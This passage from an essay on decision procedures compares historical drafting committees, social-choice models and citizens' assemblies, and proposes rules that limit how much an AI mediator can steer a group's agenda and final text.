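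Sometimes the mediator doesn't need to resolve the conflict. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a system that turns people's comments into a set of statements within a word limit and allows those statements to contradict one another. It aims to give each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, so a view shared by nine people out of ten should take up nine-tenths of the length. In tests on drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements, the system, which uses GPT-4o, represented people's views better than four simpler methods. A mediator that summarises public comments for a council can also leave the contradictions in, though the council will have to resolve them when it sets a budget.

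### Morris and the Committee of Style

Making an agreed text coherent is an old problem. In 1787, after more than three months of debate, the convention that wrote the U.S. Constitution elected a committee of five to arrange the articles it had agreed on and revise their style. The committee's chair asked Gouverneur Morris, a delegate from Pennsylvania, to write the draft. Morris took three days, and the convention adopted his draft with few changes.

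Treanor (2021), in *The Case of the Dishonest Scrivener*, compared this draft with the provisions the delegates had already approved and found fifteen changes of substance. Treanor argues that Morris made them covertly, to win points he had lost in debate. The clearest example is the Contract Clause, which stops states from undoing contracts. The delegates had rejected it, but the committee put it back with wording that could also cover contracts made by the states themselves. The committee also removed "justly" from the clause on escaped slaves, because the word implied that slavery was just.

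Other changes look more like editing. The earlier text made the Constitution the supreme law "of the several states", and Morris changed this to "of the Land". The legal writer Bryan Garner considers the change momentous because it suggested that federal authority stood over the states. He thinks it helped prepare the way for courts to strike down laws. In an 1814 letter, Morris admitted choosing phrases about the judiciary that expressed "my own notions" without alarming other delegates.

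In *Framing the Framer*, the legal scholar David Schwartz disputes the charge that Morris was dishonest. Morris's admission covers only one provision, which in Schwartz's view barely changed in substance. At least two other members of the committee shared Morris's belief in a strong national government, so the changes are as consistent with good faith as with deceit. Morris also had no single authoritative draft to depart from. Above all, the delegates had three full days to read a text of about 4,500 words, and they made several corrections before approving it.

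Schwartz is more convincing about motive, since the direct evidence is thin. But the case still isn't reassuring for anyone who wants an AI mediator to tidy up agreed text. Schwartz agrees that the committee did more than polish the prose, and that its wording strengthened one side in later disputes about the Constitution's meaning. An editor acting in good faith could have made the same changes, and limiting the committee's mandate to style did not prevent them.

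The delegates' review was a real safeguard, but they had to find the changes themselves. Treanor reports that before 2021 no scholar had systematically compared the two versions. Software can now make this comparison in seconds, so a group can require a list of every alteration before it votes on the final text. The list has to be complete, because if the mediator reports only the changes it classifies as substantive, the group is relying on the same judgement it wanted to check.

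A group could also agree that the text it voted on prevails wherever the edited version means something different. American courts have sometimes treated the Committee of Style's work this way, reasoning that the committee had no authority over substance. *The Committee of Style and the Federalist Constitution* (Schwartz, 2022) challenges that doctrine. Such a rule protects decisions that were already clear, but it does not help the town, because its members voted for a plan that contradicts itself.

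### Chile's Harmonisation Committee

Chile tried a stricter arrangement in 2022, when an elected convention of 155 people was writing a new constitution. Each article needed a two-thirds majority. Separate committees had drafted the articles on different subjects, and the draft in May had 499 articles, with repetitions and inconsistencies. A 40-member Harmonisation Committee then had to look for these problems and propose corrections. It could not change the content of an approved article on its own, and the full convention voted on its proposals.

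The convention delivered the final text, which had 388 articles, in July. About 62% of voters rejected it in a referendum that September. They had many reasons, so the result is weak evidence about whether the harmonisation worked. But the process shows that a large assembly can have editors tidy up a long text without giving them the final say over it.

Even under this mandate, editors have to judge what counts as content. Two committees that write about the same right seldom use the same words, so an editor merging their articles has to choose one wording or write a third. A useful test is whether anyone who voted on the original would have reason to vote differently on the new version. Renumbering articles normally passes this test, but restoring a clause the delegates had rejected fails it, and replacing "several states" with "Land" might fail it too.

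Every repair of the town's plan fails the test as well. The members approved three incompatible things, so rewording can't reconcile them and any repair overturns one of the votes. An AI mediator can find the conflict, set out the possible repairs and draft the text for each. The members still have to choose one, or agree on a rule for choosing, and they need to leave time for this before their deadline. Chile's convention had about seven weeks between its first full draft and the final text. If a mediator finds the conflict only when it prepares the final version, the members may have to accept whatever repair it has already written.

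## How much agenda structure is enough, and who sets it

Most of the remedies so far are rules that the members adopt before they vote. In 1980 William Riker objected that this only moves the problem to the choice of rules. People can often see which rules favour the outcomes they want, so a group that disagrees about outcomes will disagree about rules too, and its majorities may replace rules as readily as they replace decisions. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes" because he saw rules as a longer-lasting form of preferences about outcomes.

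### A cycle among rules

The three-member committee can have this problem. Under the germaneness rule, the budget depends on how the members define the two issues. Separate votes on parks and buses give (1,1), while votes on the total and the split give (2.5,2.5).

Suppose someone suggests a third definition, on the grounds that a million spent on buses cuts twice as much pollution as a million spent on parks. The members would vote on a total that counts bus money double, and then on whether buses should get more or less than twice what parks get. On the weighted total they want 0, 6 and 9, so the median is 6. On the balance, measured as twice the parks money minus the buses money, they want 0, 7 and −2, so the median is 0. The result is (1.2,2.4). These are the distances from each member's ideal point:

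| Issues the members vote on | Budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, then buses | (1,1) | 1.41 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total, then split | (2.5,2.5) | 3.54 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Weighted total, then balance | (1.2,2.4) | 2.68 | 3.13 | 1.61 |

B and C would vote to replace the first definition with the second. A and C would then replace the second with the third, and A and B would replace the third with the first. Each definition produces a stable budget, but the members can cycle among the definitions.

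People who dislike a stable outcome can try to change the rules. Fiorina and Shepsle also mention inventing new alternatives, removing existing ones, changing the terms in which people compare them, taking the decision to a different body, and leaving the group. An AI mediator makes some of these much easier. For example, working out that a weighted total would suit C takes some arithmetic, which C could now ask the mediator to do.

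### Why rules last longer than decisions

Shepsle and Weingast replied that groups seldom let a simple majority change their rules. But a two-thirds requirement makes no difference in a committee of three, where a simple majority is already two votes. Requiring unanimity would end the cycle, because each definition is some member's favourite and that member would veto replacing it. The group would then keep whichever definition it started with, so choosing the first one would become very valuable.

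The U.S. Senate has had a similar experience. From 1949, according to Shepsle, senators proposed changes to its rules on ending debate at the start of almost every Congress. They had little success until 1975, because opponents could keep debating a proposed change unless a supermajority voted to stop them. A rule that can be used to block changes to itself can therefore survive decades of opposition, whether or not it is a good rule.

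Shepsle and Weingast also argued that trying to change the rules is risky. B would like to move from the first definition to the second, but reopening the question might lead to the third, which B likes least. If B does nothing, the existing rules stay, and B knows roughly what they will produce.

*Procedural Choice in Majoritarian Organizations* (Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu, 2012) builds a model around this kind of risk to explain why majorities keep chairs and committees that they could abolish at any time. In the paper's example, five members hold positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a single issue, and each member's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and their position. A lottery picks someone to make a proposal, which needs a majority to pass. If a vote on a major issue fails, there is a 75% chance that time runs out and the group is left with a status quo two units from the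 middle.

If everyone has an equal chance to propose, the members at the two ends can each pull the outcome about 1.85 units their way, because the middle member would rather accept that than risk the status quo. The other three get exactly what they want. The members can instead vote to give the right to propose to particular people. Even the most lopsided arrangement that can pass gives a member at one end a 25% chance of proposing and that member's more moderate neighbour a 75% chance:

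| Major issue | Average distance from the middle | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an equal chance to propose | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Most lopsided arrangement | 1.21 | 0.36 |

The lopsided arrangement puts the outcome slightly further from the middle on average, and always on the same side, but makes it much more predictable. The middle member prefers this arrangement because squared distance penalises large misses heavily, so the expected loss is about 1.60 instead of 1.78.

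The members may also choose a permanent proposer before they know which issues will come up. In the example, a member at −1 or 1 can get this job and always choose their own position, which gives the middle member a loss of 1 each time. A majority could dismiss this proposer, but another lottery would then decide who suggests the replacement arrangement, and the middle member's expected loss would be 1.04 on a major issue and 1.20 on an ordinary one. The majority therefore keeps a proposer it knows to be biased, though on major issues the difference is only 0.04.

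This helps explain why a group might tolerate an AI mediator with a known slant. It is weaker as an answer to Riker, because the members disagree about only one issue, so the middle member's vote decides the outcome and majority preferences don't cycle. The model also lets members choose only who makes the proposal. If they could instead ask everyone for a figure and adopt the median, the middle member would lose nothing and nobody would need to be in charge.

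Records from the U.S. House suggest that majorities rarely override their agenda setters. Members can force a bill out of a committee if a majority of the House signs a petition. Diermeier and colleagues cite a count of 540 such petitions between 1931 and 1998, of which 46 got enough signatures and 26 won the vote that followed. These figures don't show that members were content, since expecting a petition to succeed may have led some committees to release bills early.

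### Who writes the mediator's instructions

An AI mediator's rules are partly in its software and partly in its written instructions. Few legislators can change a rule unnoticed, but an operator can do so by editing one sentence of the instructions between two rounds of a deliberation. The Senate majority leader in Shepsle's story, for example, had to break a rule in front of the opposition. Replacing the underlying model can also change the results, even when the instructions stay the same, as Du's comparison of three models showed.

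Shepsle points out that a self-governing group cannot fully commit to its own rules, since it has "no bond to post, no hostage to give". An outside operator could strengthen that commitment by refusing to suspend a rule when two angry members ask. The group would then depend on the operator's restraint instead of its own. To reduce that risk, the group could approve and publish the AI mediator's instructions, then freeze them and the model version until the decision is over.

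When the definition is settled matters more than who writes it. As with grouping issues into packages, settling the definition before anyone has stated a figure makes it harder to aim for a particular result, though A presumably already wants low spending. If the members still can't agree on a definition, drawing lots among the proposed ones at least keeps the operator from choosing.

### Trading influence for expertise

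In 1987, the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel gave a reason unrelated to cycles for granting someone agenda power. Legislators often don't know what a policy will do, and finding out takes work. A committee will be more willing to do that work if the legislature lets it turn what it learns into policy it likes. Legislators may therefore gain from a closed rule, which stops them from amending the committee's proposal.

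A simplified version of their model shows when this works. Suppose the members agree on the bus service they want but don't know what their money will buy. Any budget is equally likely to produce a service one unit better or one unit worse than planned. A specialist can find out which, but wants a service half a unit better than the one the members want. Losses are again squared distances, and everyone can see whether the specialist has done the research.

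Without research, the members aim at their own target and miss it by one unit, so they lose 1 and the specialist loses 1.25 on average. If the specialist does the research and the members can amend the proposal, they hit their target exactly. The specialist still loses 0.25, so the research was worth 1 to the specialist. Under a closed rule, the specialist proposes a budget that produces the specialist's own target. The members accept it, because missing by half a unit costs them only 0.25. The research is now worth 1.25 to the specialist, and the best rule for the members depends on what it costs:

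| Cost of research to the specialist | Members' loss with amendments | Members' loss under a closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Between 1 and 1.25 | 1 (no research) | 0.25 |
| More than 1.25 | 1 (no research) | 1 (no research) |

The closed rule helps only in the middle row, and only if the specialist's aims are fairly close to the members', since members would reject a proposal that missed their target by more than a unit. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's own model, the unknown can take any value in a range. This gives a committee that expects amendments another reason to hold back information, because it can steer members towards what it wants by describing its findings vaguely.

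The members also have to keep their promise not to amend the specialist's proposal. Once they see it, they can work out what the research found and would do better by amending it. A specialist who expects them to do so won't do the research. Diermeier and colleagues note that the informational argument doesn't explain how a legislature commits itself.

To fit this model, an AI mediator would have to know about the consequences of the options, not only what people want. Its research would have to be burdensome enough that nobody would do it without a reward. Influence over the outcome would have to be a reward for the mediator, so it would have to care about the outcome and want roughly what the members want.

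The reward is the weakest part, because a model instructed to compare the running costs of two bus depots doesn't normally need a say over the budget in return. The comparison may cost only a few dollars, which puts it in the top row, where the members do best by having the research and keeping their right to amend. A company that runs the mediator might fit better, since it could refuse to pay for a large passenger survey unless its proposal went to a vote without amendments. Even then, the members could pay for the survey themselves, and would probably prefer that to giving up control of the budget.

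### Who sets the question for a citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies give some idea of how much structure people use when they deliberate seriously. An assembly brings together a randomly selected group, often 100 or more people, to hear evidence over several weekends and make recommendations. A government or parliament usually chooses the question, or remit, and the members almost never do. *Setting the Remit for a Climate Assembly*, a 2022 guide by Brancaforte and Pfeffer, therefore addresses its key questions to commissioners.

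Some remits are narrow. Ireland's parliament gave its 2016–2018 citizens' assembly several topics, including a single article of the constitution, on abortion. Members spent five weekends on the article, and their recommendations led to a referendum that replaced it in 2018.

Climate assemblies have usually had much more to cover. In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The target was precise, but almost any policy could contribute to it. Members worked in five groups, on subjects such as housing and transport, and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but he rejected three of them almost at once.

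Six committees of the House of Commons convened Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and parliamentary staff approved all the work on it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2020) reports that more than 100 people took part over five months. The subject was too large for everyone to study all of it, so the organisers split the members into topic groups. A later study, *Evaluation of CAUK*, rated the quality of most discussions as very good but found that the split left individual members knowing less about the full scope of their task.

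Even with seven weekends, Scotland's assembly struggled to cover its very broad remit, and many members felt rushed, according to research published by the Scottish Government. The groups running the assembly also never resolved their disagreement about how radical its approach should be. Riker's work would lead us to expect such disagreement among the people who set the agenda.

A broad remit can shift agenda power to whoever has to divide "the climate" into manageable parts, rather than give members more freedom. Members who see only one part can't easily notice that their transport plan conflicts with another group's housing plan. CAST's *Who holds the power* (2024), a briefing from a British climate research centre, argues that narrow remits give convenors too much power, often without anyone noticing, and that citizens should have more say over the agenda.

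To reconcile the two concerns, the commissioner can name a policy area on which it wants advice and can act, and the members can then choose which questions within that area to take up. An AI mediator could help the members choose by collecting suggested questions, provided that they vote on the full list and not on the mediator's selection. This arrangement would not ensure that anyone acts on the answers. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) finds that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their own processes.

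### What structure does to a discussion

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of structure better than comparisons between assemblies, which differ in too many other ways. In 1989 the psychologist Garold Stasser and two colleagues published a study in which groups of three or six students chose the best of three candidates for student president. Some facts about the candidates were known to the whole group and others to only one member. On average, groups mentioned 46% of the shared facts and only 18% of the unshared ones.

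Half of the groups were told to go through the facts before anyone stated a preference. These groups discussed more information, but in groups of six, most of the extra facts were ones that everybody had already read. In the hidden-profile experiment described earlier, GPT-4o did draw out new facts, but groups chose no better. Neither result suggests that a group needs more control over which options it votes on. Requiring each member to contribute their own facts, and then requiring the group to compare the options fact by fact, is a more promising remedy.

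Structure can also affect opinions. In a Finnish experiment published in 2019, Kim Strandberg and colleagues put people into groups with others who agreed with them on a contested political issue. Groups that talked freely moved towards more extreme views, while those with a facilitator and rules for discussion did not. Because the same groups had both the rules and the facilitator, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the rules and how much to the facilitator's discretion.

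Some existing platforms rely mostly on structure. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI to support large-scale deliberation, describes systems that limit how often each person can comment, remove direct replies, allocate speaking turns automatically and follow a timed agenda. Software can enforce these rules without deciding what is worth discussing. The paper also recommends giving people several options instead of a single AI recommendation, which could anchor their views.

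Enríquez and colleagues also cite a study in which participants felt better represented when they read comments that started close to their own views and gradually became more different. They suggest that AI systems could adjust features like this for each participant. A model that keeps changing the order of comments for each person is exercising discretion rather than following a structure such as a published ordering rule, and no two participants would see the same discussion.

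### Four ways to run the same deliberation

Groups that use an AI mediator have roughly four regimes to choose from:

- On an open floor, anyone may propose anything at any time, and the mediator drafts whatever people ask for.
- With fixed rules only, members write the options, and the mediator lists them, counts the votes and stops when the rules require.
- With bounded drafting, the same rules apply, but the mediator may also write options and point out conflicts. It can't remove a member's option, change the order or decide when to stop.
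- With full agenda control, the mediator settles the whole agenda.

Nobody has compared all four in one experiment, so the ratings below are judgements based on the theory and partial evidence.

| | Open floor | Fixed rules only | Bounded drafting | Full agenda control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Can prolong voting indefinitely | Can't prolong voting | Can't prolong voting | Mediator can stop a cycle or exploit it |
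| Endless revision | Likely if members care enough to keep voting | Ends on schedule | Ends on schedule | Ends when the mediator chooses |
| Package coherence | Poor, and repairs may not last | Depends on members noticing conflicts | Good, if members choose the repair | Good, but the mediator chooses whose plan survives |
| Steering by the mediator | Some, through wording | Very little | Moderate, through drafts and wording | Severe |
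| Adaptability | High | Low | Fairly high | High, if its judgement is good |

Full agenda control does better than bounded drafting only on adaptability, and only when something unexpected happens that the members can't deal with in time. That advantage could matter in an emergency. Full control could also be acceptable when little is at stake and the group can easily reverse the decision, such as the order of topics at next week's meeting.

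The choice between fixed rules only and bounded drafting is closer. A group of seven people who write well and trust each other may gain little from machine drafts, and doing without them avoids some steering. With thousands of participants, somebody has to condense the contributions, and members can't read everything to check the result.

### A minimal set of rules

Bounded drafting needs surprisingly few rules. Each of these prevents a particular failure:

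| Rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Fix the question, and what happens if nothing passes, before people state their positions. | The mediator can make its draft look good by choosing what to compare it with. |
| List every option that a member submits, and let members add more after they see the mediator's drafts. | The drafts can leave out what a majority wants. |
| Close the list, then count everyone's rankings once, by a formula and tie-break chosen in advance. | Voting can cycle, and the order of votes can decide the result. |
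| Set the number of rounds or the closing date in advance. | Revision continues, or the mediator stops at a convenient moment. |
| Check the winning option for conflicts, and let the members choose the repair. | The group adopts a plan it can't carry out, or the mediator picks whose plan it becomes. |
| Put the final text to a vote against the status quo. | The group can end up with something that a majority likes less than what it had. |
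| Apply changes to the rules, the instructions or the model only to later decisions. | People who expect to lose can reopen the rules, and the operator can quietly change them. |

If the status quo is also on the ranked list, the final vote is usually a formality. The vote matters when the rankings contain a cycle or when a repair has changed the winning text.

This list leaves out the germaneness rule, which works well when issues divide naturally into single numbers but isn't necessary once members rank a closed list of complete options. Leaving it out also avoids the argument over how to define the issues. However, ranking a long list of complete options is harder than choosing a single number, so a group with many separate issues may still want to decide some of them one at a time.

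The three-member committee shows what drafting adds. Suppose the list contains the status quo of (1,1) and each member's ideal budget. Then (1,1) wins, because it beats each ideal budget by two votes to one. If the mediator adds (2,2), that budget beats all the others, since B and C prefer it to (1,1). The mediator has given a majority a budget it prefers, which nobody had thought of or bothered to write down.

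But the mediator could have added (1.2,0.3) instead. It would have won, because A and B prefer it to (1,1) and it also beats every member's ideal budget. Total spending would then have been 1.5 million instead of 4 million. Members therefore need to be able to add options after seeing the drafts. B or C can respond with (2,2), which both prefer to (1.2,0.3). A can also submit (0.8,2.2) to create a cycle. Keeping all late additions sealed until the list closes makes such a cycle harder to plan, and the agreed tie-break resolves any that still occur.

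The right to add options protects only people who use it. A member with little time may accept whatever the mediator has written and may not realise that a better budget exists. As an inexpensive precaution, the group can ask two models from different companies for drafts and list both sets. A slant in one model then matters less, unless the other shares it. Too many drafts would make the list tiring to rank and cycles more likely, so the group should limit the number of drafts from each model, but not the number of options members submit.

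The mediator still uses judgement in wording its drafts and deciding which conflicts to report, and members may also want it to merge options that look the same. Members can limit this judgement by letting anyone who submitted an option refuse a merger and letting anyone report a conflict the mediator missed.

### What too much structure costs

Every rule on the list excludes something. A good proposal may arrive the day after the deadline for proposals. A question fixed in advance may turn out to be the wrong one, as when a group agrees to choose between two depot sites and then learns that it doesn't need a depot. Groups can allow for this by leaving one session free for a topic members choose late, or by letting a large majority declare that the question was mistaken and start again. Both make the process less predictable, and members who are losing may try to exploit them.

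Structure also tends to favour the status quo. The advantage is mild when a proposal needs only a simple majority to beat the status quo. It grows when change needs more votes, or when a proposal must pass several stages and can fail at any of them. The US Senate is an extreme case. In 1806, while tidying up its rules, it removed, perhaps by accident, the procedure that had let a majority end a debate. From then until 1917, according to Shepsle, it could end a debate only by unanimous consent. It changed the rule after a few senators blocked a proposal to arm merchant ships against attacks by the German navy.

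The status quo may also get worse while the group follows its procedure. If a building's roof is leaking, the damage grows while residents keep rejecting repair plans. A rule that treats "no decision" as the safe result then favours the residents least affected by the leak. The group could choose a different fallback in advance, such as the cheapest repair that an independent surveyor considers adequate.

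A group can also limit the advantage by making decisions expire. If the committee's budget lasts for one year, and the next year's process starts from a fallback that the members chose before either vote, those who lose this time know when they can try again and have less reason to attack the rules in the meantime. This suits budgets better than projects such as bridges, which a group can't sensibly reconsider every year once construction has begun.
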